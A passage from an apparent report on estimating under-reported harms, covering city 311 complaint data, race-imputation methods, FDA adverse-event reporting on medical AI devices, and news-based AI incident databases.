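| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, though each link was modest. An area whose white share of the population was one standard deviation above average reported 5.8% faster, after accounting for the type and seriousness of the problem. Areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, and those with more Hispanic residents slightly faster. In Chicago, a larger Black population was also associated with slower reporting, but some of the other links differed from New York's, so an analyst should not apply one city's correction to another.

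Densely populated areas also reported faster, presumably because more people walk past each tree. The rate therefore describes how quickly a place reports a problem, which depends on more than how willing each resident is to complain.

Liu and colleagues used storms to check their estimates, because they knew roughly when the trees fell. After Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York in August 2020, they sorted the reported problems into 30 groups by predicted delay. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 for group averages but only 0.20 for individual problems, so the method is much better for comparing types of problem and areas than for estimating how long one particular tree has been down.

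The estimates also help the city decide what to fix. The most dangerous problems took about 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to respond, so a campaign to encourage reporting there would not have removed the main delay.

### Comparing neighbours, buildings and inspections

When a problem attracts only one report, or none, an analyst needs other evidence that it exists. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses the fact that floods spread, so a district with no reports has probably flooded if residents of every surrounding district report flooding. The paper applies this to street-flood reports after Hurricane Ida in 2021, using 2,221 census tracts (small areas with a few thousand residents each). Its model estimates the chance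 that each tract flooded and the chance that residents of a flooded tract report it, given their income, race, age and other characteristics.

When the results were pooled with those from two other storms, white residents' estimated reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'. These figures are averages over tracts, weighted by where each group lives, because the model has no information about who filed each report. It therefore assigns the same reporting rate to Black and white residents of the same tract.

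The evidence for the demographic differences is also indirect. A version of the model that gave every tract the same reporting rate predicted later reports about as well as the version with demographic differences. They scored 0.682 and 0.680 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The similar scores don't rule out real differences, because the later reports reflect the same unequal reporting. Nobody had a record of which streets actually flooded, so the 24% depends on the model's assumptions in a way that a count of duplicates does not.

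In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) used each building's age, boiler, ownership and other features to predict whether it would break the city's heating rules, then checked whether tenants had complained. In 19,317 buildings, about 14% of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. The areas around these buildings had more residents with limited English, more minority residents and higher unemployment than areas where tenants complained more than predicted.

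Many of those 19,317 buildings may have been warm. The city had recorded heating violations in only about 5% of the buildings over three years, and the model was right about 75% of the time. If inspectors mostly visit buildings where tenants complain, the violation records also leave out buildings where tenants don't complain, and a model trained on those records has the same gap.

Inspections that don't depend on complaints avoid this circularity. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections, after removing inspections that seemed to respond to a report. Predictions from reports alone had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection results. Adding inspection data raised the correlation to 0.53. Reports still helped where inspections were scarce and reports reflected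 real conditions, as they did for rats.

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) correct biased official figures on disaster losses using measurements that don't depend on how officials count losses, such as sensor readings. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) flags areas whose pattern of crime reports differs from that of similar areas. It does not estimate the missing crime and treats a flag only as a reason to investigate. If similar areas all under-report in the same way, the method will flag none of them.

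*Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) proposes using duplicate reports to correct an AI system that sorts complaints about New York buildings, so that it doesn't neglect areas where people complain less. But its formula lowers an area's estimated readiness to report as the share of duplicates rises, when it should raise it. The formula sets readiness at 1 minus the share of reports that are duplicates. Elm Park had 3 duplicates among 6 reports, which gives 0.5, and Mill Lane had 1 among 4, which gives 0.75, so the quieter neighbourhood is rated as more ready to report. Dividing reports by these figures, as the paper proposes, yields 12 problems in Elm Park and about 5 in Mill Lane, when each had 3. The paper describes applying the correction to the buildings data as future work, so the formula can still be fixed before then.

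### From fallen trees to refused loans

Hundreds of people could report a fallen tree, but usually only the applicant can report a refused loan. Nobody else can send a second, independent report, and if she stays silent, the refusal never enters the records. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. The same limitation applies to most individual decisions that AI systems make or influence, such as those on loans, benefits, visas and job applications.

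The benchmark problem remains even if an analyst treats the software fault, rather than each refusal, as the problem being reported. Every borrower in a penalised postcode could then report the same fault, but ten reports a month could come from 20 refused borrowers, half of whom complain, or from 1,000 who almost never do.

The method suits AI systems that treat many people identically. Suppose a city's chatbot gives one wrong answer about eviction to everyone who asks in Polish and another to everyone who asks in English. If the city knows how many people ask in each language, the time between reports would indicate which speakers are slower to report. Someone would have to recognise which reports concern the same error. A news story that prompted fifty people to write in on one day would also spoil the estimate, because the reports would no longer be independent.

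Random audits look like the best replacement for private decisions, since they check loans the way scheduled inspections check streets. Suppose a lender has refused 10,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 100 members of each group have justifiably complained, so the groups look equally badly treated. Auditors then re-examine 200 randomly chosen refusals from each group and find 20 errors in group A and 40 in group B.

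| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors in 200 audited refusals | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Estimated wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Justified complaints | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated report-to-incidence ratio | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Group B suffers twice the harm but reports half as much of it. Because the sample is small, group B's true error rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 25%. A larger audit would narrow that range. The auditors need access to the lender's files and a way to recognise a wrong decision, and they would still miss people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

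When several organisations hear about the same harms, an analyst can use the overlap between their records to estimate how many cases they all missed. Suppose an advice charity knows of 60 people whose benefits an algorithm wrongly stopped, an ombudsman knows of 40, and 20 people are on both lists. The charity has found half of the ombudsman's cases. If the lists are independent, it has probably found about half of all cases, which makes the total about 120. The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 40 are missing from both. If the charity refers its clients to the ombudsman, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

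Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used a more flexible version that allows for such links between sources. They classified the sources for each fatal incident as international organisations, governments, charities or the media. The records for 2014–2025 contained 25,712 deaths, and Zens and Sigman estimated the true number at between 31,922 and 41,413. Incidents with fewer deaths were more likely to go unrecorded.

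All the data came through a single database, the Missing Migrants Project, whose staff may not have noted every source for an incident. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of deaths the database sets out to record. An analyst of AI harms would likewise miss people who would never approach the charity or the ombudsman, because comparing the two lists cannot reveal them. The analyst would also need names or case numbers to match the lists, and some complainants will not want to give them.

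*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) presents another possible method, which does not need multiple reports of the same case. As mentioned earlier, it assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whatever their group. It also assumes that there are no false reports and that, within a group, doctors are equally likely to diagnose any real case. If doctors diagnose one group half as often as another with the same symptoms, the method therefore estimates that they find half as large a share of that group's real cases, and corrects for the difference.

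The assumption about symptoms is hard to accept for discrimination by an AI system. Suppose that among applicants with identical finances, 10% of one group and 5% of another complain that they were wrongly refused a loan. Someone using the method would conclude that the first group complains twice as readily, even if the lender had wronged people in that group twice as often. The method could still help where a system harms people because of their circumstances and treats people in the same circumstances alike.

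### Records without group labels

All of these methods require the analyst to know which group each person belongs to, or at least the mix of groups in each place. The city studies could use census figures for neighbourhoods, but lenders, employers and benefits agencies often have no record of the characteristics that define the groups.

Sometimes records leave out race and ethnicity because of the law. US lenders generally may not ask about either when someone applies for a car loan or a credit card, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). Mortgages are an exception because another law requires lenders to collect and report this information. Dai and colleagues needed that information to compare racial groups in their mortgage experiment.

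In other cases nobody asks, or few people answer. Most US states, including California, do not collect race when citizens register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity, but only about 6% have done so.

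Disability, language and migration status are often even harder to find in the records. An agency designs its forms to collect what it needs for a decision, so it may not ask for a claimant's first language, which seldom affects what she is owed. A job applicant may hide a disability because she expects it to count against her, and a migrant without secure status has reason to hide that status from almost everyone.

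People who compile records after the event can also leave out labels. Jiao and colleagues did not label their 1,331 incidents involving children by country, so nobody can use the collection to compare regions. None of the records includes a child's own account.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

When race is missing, US analysts often estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The census shows how common each surname is in each racial group and where the members of each group live. Bayes' rule combines the two:

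P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

In an invented example with only two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. One of them lives in a district that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and district figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white (the 10,000s cancel out). The probability that this person is Black is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%. If the two district figures were swapped, it would be 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.4), or 86%.

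The rule assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another. The bigger danger arises when an analyst uses the guesses to measure discrimination. Xin and colleagues show that each guessed group mixes people from different true groups, which tends to make disparities look smaller than they are. But if the errors are related to how the system treats people, disparities can look larger.

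Both can happen with the same population and the same guesses about race. In a hypothetical example, two postcodes have 1,000 loan applicants each. Northfield's applicants are 80% Black and 20% white, and Southfield's are 20% Black and 80% white. An auditor who knows only the postcodes labels everyone in Northfield Black and everyone in Southfield white. The table compares two lenders. The first refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, wherever they live. The second refuses 30% of applicants from Northfield and 10% from Southfield, whatever their race.

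| What the lender penalises | True refusal rates (Black, white) | True gap | Rates the auditor sees | Gap the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30%, 10% | 20 points | 26%, 14% | 12 points |
| Postcode | 26%, 14% | 12 points | 30%, 10% | 20 points |

The auditor's estimate of the racial gap is too low if the lender discriminates directly by race and too high if it penalises a postcode. She can't correct the figure without knowing which kind of lender it is. If she makes no assumption about the lender, refusal rates of 30% and 10% in the two postcodes are compatible with any racial gap from 40 points against Black applicants to 20 points against white applicants. Using surnames as well would narrow this range but would not reduce it to a single figure.

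Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to average car-insurance premiums in their areas, and found that using guessed race instead could make disparities look smaller or larger than they were. Earlier researchers mostly found that guessed race exaggerated disparities in mortgage data, but some found that it understated them. From 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used guessed race in a series of cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank, and critics questioned whether such guesses could support penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered or accepted similar methods for testing insurers' models.

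BISG also does not help identify many of the groups most likely to be missing from the records. A surname and an address reveal little about whether someone is disabled, and they cannot distinguish a migrant without secure status from a citizen who has the same surname and lives next door.

### The dispute over collecting the data

A file of people's race, disability or migration status can do harm, even though asking everyone for these details is the obvious alternative to guessing. The dangers Osoba and colleagues list include someone identifying individuals from supposedly anonymous totals, an organisation using data collected to detect discrimination in order to discriminate, and people losing trust in an organisation that gathers such information. These harms are worst for the groups that the measurement is meant to protect, and they grow with the amount of data and how long the organisation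 keeps it. For migrants, the worst reuse would be by an immigration authority that demanded the file.

Voluntary disclosure addresses the complaint about consent, but the people who volunteer may not be typical. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this statistically. They could identify the direction of the bias in the company's AI systems but could not reliably estimate its size.

Companies can also keep the sensitive data away from the people who run the system. Airbnb and Meta have both used outside organisations to help measure racial disparities. LinkedIn divides the work between two of its own teams. Its Responsible AI team holds estimates of members' race, from BISG and the voluntary survey, and a product team holds records of what the algorithm did. Software matches the two sets of records using encrypted identifiers. The Responsible AI team then adds up encrypted results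 that it cannot read, and the product team decrypts only the totals. Afterwards, LinkedIn deletes the individual members' data used in the calculation.

LinkedIn also changes some of the survey answers at random before using them, so that no single record proves what a member said. Suppose the software keeps half of the answers and spreads the rest evenly over the other five racial categories. If 20% of members belong to a category, it will appear in 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 18% of the altered answers. An analyst who knows these probabilities can calculate the 20% from the 18% without learning any one person's race.

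These safeguards answer much of the privacy objection, at least for race on a large platform. They do less for accountability, because LinkedIn decides which measurements to run and its rules forbid some of them. The rules also set a minimum population size so that no one can be identified, and that minimum would exclude the smallest groups.

Legal exceptions such as the one for US mortgages can force reluctant companies to collect the data, and they let outsiders check the results. Such a rule is harder to defend for migration status, because the state that requires the record may also deport people.

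An audit is a compromise, because the auditors need group labels only for the cases they sample. They could ask a few hundred benefit claimants about their language, disability or migration status through an organisation the claimants trust, then destroy the answers after counting them. Some people would still refuse, and if those with the most to fear refused most often, the audit would have the least information about them.

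## Adverse-event reports on medical AI

US law requires medical device makers to tell the FDA when a product, including one that uses AI, may have killed or seriously injured someone. The FDA can therefore learn of a harm even when the patient doesn't know that software read her scan, but only if someone else notices the error and connects it with the software.

In medicine, an adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The FDA lists adverse events involving devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

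### How a report reaches MAUDE

If a radiologist realises that an AI program missed a brain haemorrhage, she or the patient may report it to the FDA, but neither has to. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation.

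The manufacturer first decides whether the event is reportable. A death or serious injury is reportable if the device caused or may have contributed to it. A malfunction, meaning the device failed to work as intended, is reportable if the same failure would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the event to report it, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

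Companies often miss the deadline for reporting adverse events. Of 4.4 million medical device reports from September 2019 to December 2022, 71% arrived on time, 13.6% arrived late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates (HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*).

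Some reports also combine many events. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let companies submit quarterly spreadsheets, but it kept allowing summaries through exemptions it never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ that found about 11% of these summaries wrongly stated that they covered a single event. This hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone counting reports.

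### What the reports on AI contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) could link only 943 adverse-event reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, an earlier and narrower count, found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 on products that consist only of software. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices in those years.

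Most AI devices have no reports, and a few products account for most of the 943 that exist. A laboratory system that identifies microbes has 319 and a blood glucose monitor has 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98% figure, because the four types of product with the most reports account for only 776, or 82%.

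The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and these manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

Companies classed 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of those for other devices. Another 84 AI reports concerned injuries, and two concerned deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report linked the death to it. In one of the injury reports, a heart-scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

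Many reports also lack basic facts.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts in the paper for the second row come to 65%, not 73%, which is still well above the figure for devices generally.)

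The missing locations matter most for detecting unequal harm. An AI program that works well in one hospital can do badly in another whose patients differ from those in its training data. If reports don't show whether they came from a rural clinic or a city hospital, an analyst cannot see that the problems are concentrated in one of them. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. In one case, the glucose monitor's maker recorded that the user had refused to help its staff investigate.

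### Errors that show up only across patients

Even complete forms would miss the kind of harm that AI systems are especially likely to cause. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If she turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned, since its estimate left a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, and nobody could discover this from one patient's case.

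The same problem arises when a program is slightly less accurate for one group. In an invented example, a chain of hospitals uses AI to look for lung cancer on scans. Over a year, 1,200 of its patients turn out to have cancer, and doctors report one in ten of the cancers the program missed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cancers the program missed | 100 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
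| Misses if both groups had group A's rate | 100 | 20 |
| Misses that doctors report | 10 | 3 |

The program missed ten more cancers in group B than it would have if it were equally accurate for both groups. Nobody can tell which ten of the 30 misses these were. Each looks like the misses in group A, and hospitals expect some misses from a program that finds about nine cancers in ten. A doctor may still report one as an injury, but she will describe only a missed cancer, because she can't see a difference between groups.

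The difference can't be detected from the reports either. Three came from group B and equal accuracy would have produced about two, but one extra report could easily be due to chance.

The hospitals' full records show the gap, but not conclusively. With only 200 group B patients, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20 even if the program were equally accurate for both groups. If five such chains pooled their records and found the same rates, that probability would be less than one in 10,000. An oversight body therefore needs data from many hospitals to detect a difference of this size, even if every hospital keeps perfect records.

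MAUDE was built to monitor hardware such as stents and hip implants, and its problem codes reflect that. In reports that the FDA received from April to August 2026, the most common code was for implants that failed to fuse with bone, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. A company could file a missed cancer under the second most common code, "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". None of the 40 most common codes describes a device that works worse for some patients than for others, a fault that affects pulse oximeters as well as medical AI.

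Babic and colleagues mention another problem that produces no reports. Emergency doctors may ignore a program for prioritising patients if they find it useless. They have no reason to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer may never hear about it.

### Recalls without any reports

Recalls are a rough check on MAUDE because they identify devices with problems serious enough for the manufacturer to act. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and searched for each one in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

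Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The table lists the sources that mentioned each device.

| Source | All devices | Recalled devices |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

MAUDE had no report on 29 of the 43 recalled devices, and 22 of those 29 did not appear among the European notices either. Matching records by device and manufacturer name may have missed some reports. A company can also find a fault in its own tests and recall the device before it hurts anyone. Even so, someone who treated the absence of MAUDE reports as evidence of safety would have been wrong about most of the recalled devices.

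Devices with a clinical performance study had a lower recall rate (2.6%) than devices without one (7.8%) or with no information about one (7.2%). The evidence that the studies themselves made the difference is weaker. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, missing information was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference.

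Many devices reach the market without anyone testing whether they help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. The available studies often excluded vulnerable people and compared few subgroups. A difference in accuracy between groups may therefore go unmeasured before a device is sold and unreported afterwards.

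Lunde adds that FDA clearance often leads to sales worldwide, and researchers can learn even less about harm in many other countries. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. It was an expert overview, not a systematic review, but it drew on the researchers' own attempts to search for AI devices. India and China do not publish individual adverse-event reports, and Singapore allows access only to manufacturers and health professionals.

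Most of the databases did not mark which devices use AI. Search tools were poor, and details of approvals, adverse events and recalls were often in separate databases with different naming systems. The researchers compare the result to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but not smaller objects.

### How much goes unreported

Kale and colleagues say device problems can go unreported because staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in a place where nobody reports such problems. They expected indirect harm from AI to be reported especially rarely.

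The best available figures on devices come from surveys of health workers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled such surveys and estimated that 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. If both figures describe the same people, only about 38% of those who had encountered an event had ever reported one. The share of events reported is probably even lower, because someone who saw ten and reported one counts as having reported. Results varied widely between surveys, however, and the two averages come from different sets of studies.

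Researchers have been estimating under-reporting for longer in drug safety. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. For vaccines, Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated that VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. No comparable estimate exists for AI devices, and the wide range for one well-known reaction suggests that a single correction factor should not be borrowed from drugs or vaccines.

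Vaccine monitoring also has a denominator that MAUDE lacks. The myocarditis replay used CDC's count of vaccinated people, but nobody counts the patients whose scans each AI program has read.

### What aviation gains by protecting reporters

The FDA must not publish information from drug, vaccine or device reports that identifies individual patients. Aviation reporting goes further by also protecting people who admit their own mistakes. US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

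Pilots can be frank with NASA partly because it has no power to punish them. Medical AI could benefit from the same arrangement. A doctor who accepted a program's wrong answer could explain how the software misled her, but she may fear that her report will be used against her. Babic and colleagues found that many reports classed as device malfunctions involved mistakes by users or analysts, and MAUDE doesn't track how such mistakes arise.

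Protecting reporters also has drawbacks. Once NASA has removed the names, nobody else can go back to the reporter with questions. The system also cannot show how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report. And confidentiality only encourages reports from people who already know that something went wrong. It would not produce any extra reports about the lung-cancer program's lower accuracy for group B, because no doctor has seen that pattern.

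### The case for passive reporting

Passive surveillance systems like MAUDE are inexpensive to run and have wide coverage. The FDA has been receiving about 6 million adverse-event reports a year on all its products, and running the databases cost about $37 million, or roughly $6 per report, not counting the work of the companies and hospitals that write them. The agency can learn of problems with any device from any part of the country, including problems that nobody thought to look for.

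Passive reporting works best for rare, striking events. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* points out that trials before approval enrol fairly small, carefully selected groups. If a fault injures one patient in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 1% chance of including an injured patient. Among a million patients, about ten would be injured, and even if doctors reported only one in five of these injuries, the FDA would receive about two reports. Two reports were enough to reveal a dangerous fault in the remote monitoring system whose alerts never arrived.

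In March 2026, the FDA made these reports easier to use by launching the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform that publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. The FDA planned to move MAUDE's reports there by the end of May. MAUDE's search tool covered only the previous ten years and returned at most 500 records at a time (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction*). Better searching would have made Babic and colleagues' work easier, but it can't supply locations that nobody recorded or differences that can't be seen in a single patient.

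### Surveillance that does not wait for an event

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA regular updates, perhaps every three months, even when nothing has gone wrong. Each update would say whether the company had significantly changed the training data or started selling the device for use in different conditions. A change in conditions matters because accuracy can fall when the patients are different, even if the software stays the same. For example, a program developed on younger men with obesity may do worse on older men without it, even if both groups have the same rate of diabetes.

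The updates would also include tests of whether similar patients receive similar results, and assessments of accuracy across demographic and socioeconomic groups. In the lung-cancer example, the accuracy assessment would compare the 10% and 15% miss rates. Babic and colleagues also want independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before companies file the reports, and labels describing the people on whom the developer tested the device. If a label showed that the developer had tested a program only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a hospital in California would know not to assume that it works equally well for young Black women.

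These proposals would still leave manufacturers to assess their own products. A company may not know which patients turned out to have cancer, because hospitals hold that information. Ong and colleagues suggest linking regulators' databases so that software can look for falling accuracy across countries. Each regulator would keep control of its own data. They would start with a minimum set of public facts about every approved device. They acknowledge that this would take money, staff and common standards that many regulators lack, and that regulators currently have stronger incentives to speed up approval than to gather evidence afterwards.

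The FDA has begun to consider monitoring of this kind. A discussion paper that the FDA (2026) issued in August asked how it should monitor devices that use generative AI once they are on sale, among other questions. It drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In November, the head of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, said the FDA had hired ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). ECRI is looking for hospitals to volunteer. Large hospitals with their own data teams could join most easily, while a rural clinic with few staff might stay out, leaving its patients' results unmeasured.

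## AI incident databases built from news and submissions

Few AI products outside medicine are subject to a reporting duty like the one the FDA imposes. Researchers who want a broad record of AI harm mostly use databases compiled from news stories. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

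Anyone can search these databases, which cover almost every kind of AI system, but their methods for selecting and counting cases differ.

### From event to entry

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe had falsely recorded a patient as taking illegal drugs. Someone submitted the article to the AI Incident Database, which by late September listed the error as Incident 1695. The hospital comment scheme described earlier took comments only from clinicians, but this patient's case entered a public record through a news report.

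Most submissions to the AI Incident Database are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Editors read each one and decide whether to include it. Their definition of an incident covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The editors do not define harm strictly, and Richards and colleagues report that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of near harm.

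The first entries in the AI Incident Database came from links that two researchers had gathered and from the top three pages of related Google searches. In its account of this history, the database advises users to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents known in the industry.

A small group has since sent most of the submissions. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most people submit only one report, while a handful have submitted hundreds. The most active are current or former editors, so the database depends heavily on what a few people happen to read. Some contributors use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages. One of the newest entries in September 2026 came from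 a Swiss newspaper article in German.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. The company Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.

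The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone would presumably be a hazard under these definitions, but the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident.

The language models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If a model first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only possible harm, the event becomes a hazard. Another model then writes the summary and lists the country and the affected groups, using up to three articles from different outlets. It favours outlets that rank highly in their own countries. It writes the summary when it creates the entry, so if a later article reveals that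 most of the victims were migrants, the summary may not mention this.

The first step probably excludes many of the harms that are hardest to observe. A local newspaper might report, without mentioning AI, that a benefits office's "new computer system" wrongly stopped people's payments. Event Registry might not tag the story as about AI, and the OECD's models would then never receive it.

AIAAIC works more like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public can submit cases, mostly from news and trade publications, and editors review them.

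### What the totals count

In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 21 September, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1697, although entry numbers are identifiers and not an exact count.

The OECD's total is larger partly because its software sometimes counts one event several times. The software adds new articles to an entry for only four days after the event. Suppose police wrongly arrest a man on 1 March because of a facial recognition error, and newspapers report it the next day. He sues the police in June, and they pay him compensation the following January. The software may treat the reports of the lawsuit and the payment as new events, creating three entries for one arrest.

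The OECD tries to avoid duplicate entries by comparing each new event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar. It then uses a language model to determine whether any of them belong together, but warns that later articles about an event are still likely to be recorded as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, they were left with three individual cases.

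Splitting one incident into several entries also overrepresents victims whose cases stay in the news. A man who can afford to sue over his arrest may generate new stories for years, while someone with an identical arrest and no lawyer will get one entry at most.

The AI Incident Database more often has the opposite problem, because one entry can cover very many people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The database records the whole scandal as one incident, as it does the false entry in one Australian patient's notes. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension between treating such a scandal as one event and treating the harm to each family as its own incident.

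Pooling the databases shows how much the totals depend on these choices. *Whose Risks Count?* combined all three as they stood in September 2026. It used language models to remove OECD records that did not describe actual harm from an AI system, and then to group records of the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the OECD alone had listed in the spring. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor, and the other 2,872 appeared in at least one of the other two databases.

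A rising total is also hard to interpret. According to the OECD's website in May 2026, AI incidents seemed to be attracting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall because newspapers publish more articles about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI systems harm as many people as before.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some were gaining coverage relative to the others while some were losing it. A theme may lose coverage because the harm has become less common or because journalists have grown used to it.

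### How geography shapes the news

Nobody has a complete list of AI harms to compare with the news, but such lists exist for natural disasters. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 188 disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from established databases and searched for coverage of each one in about 42 million English, Spanish and French articles from the first half of 2020.

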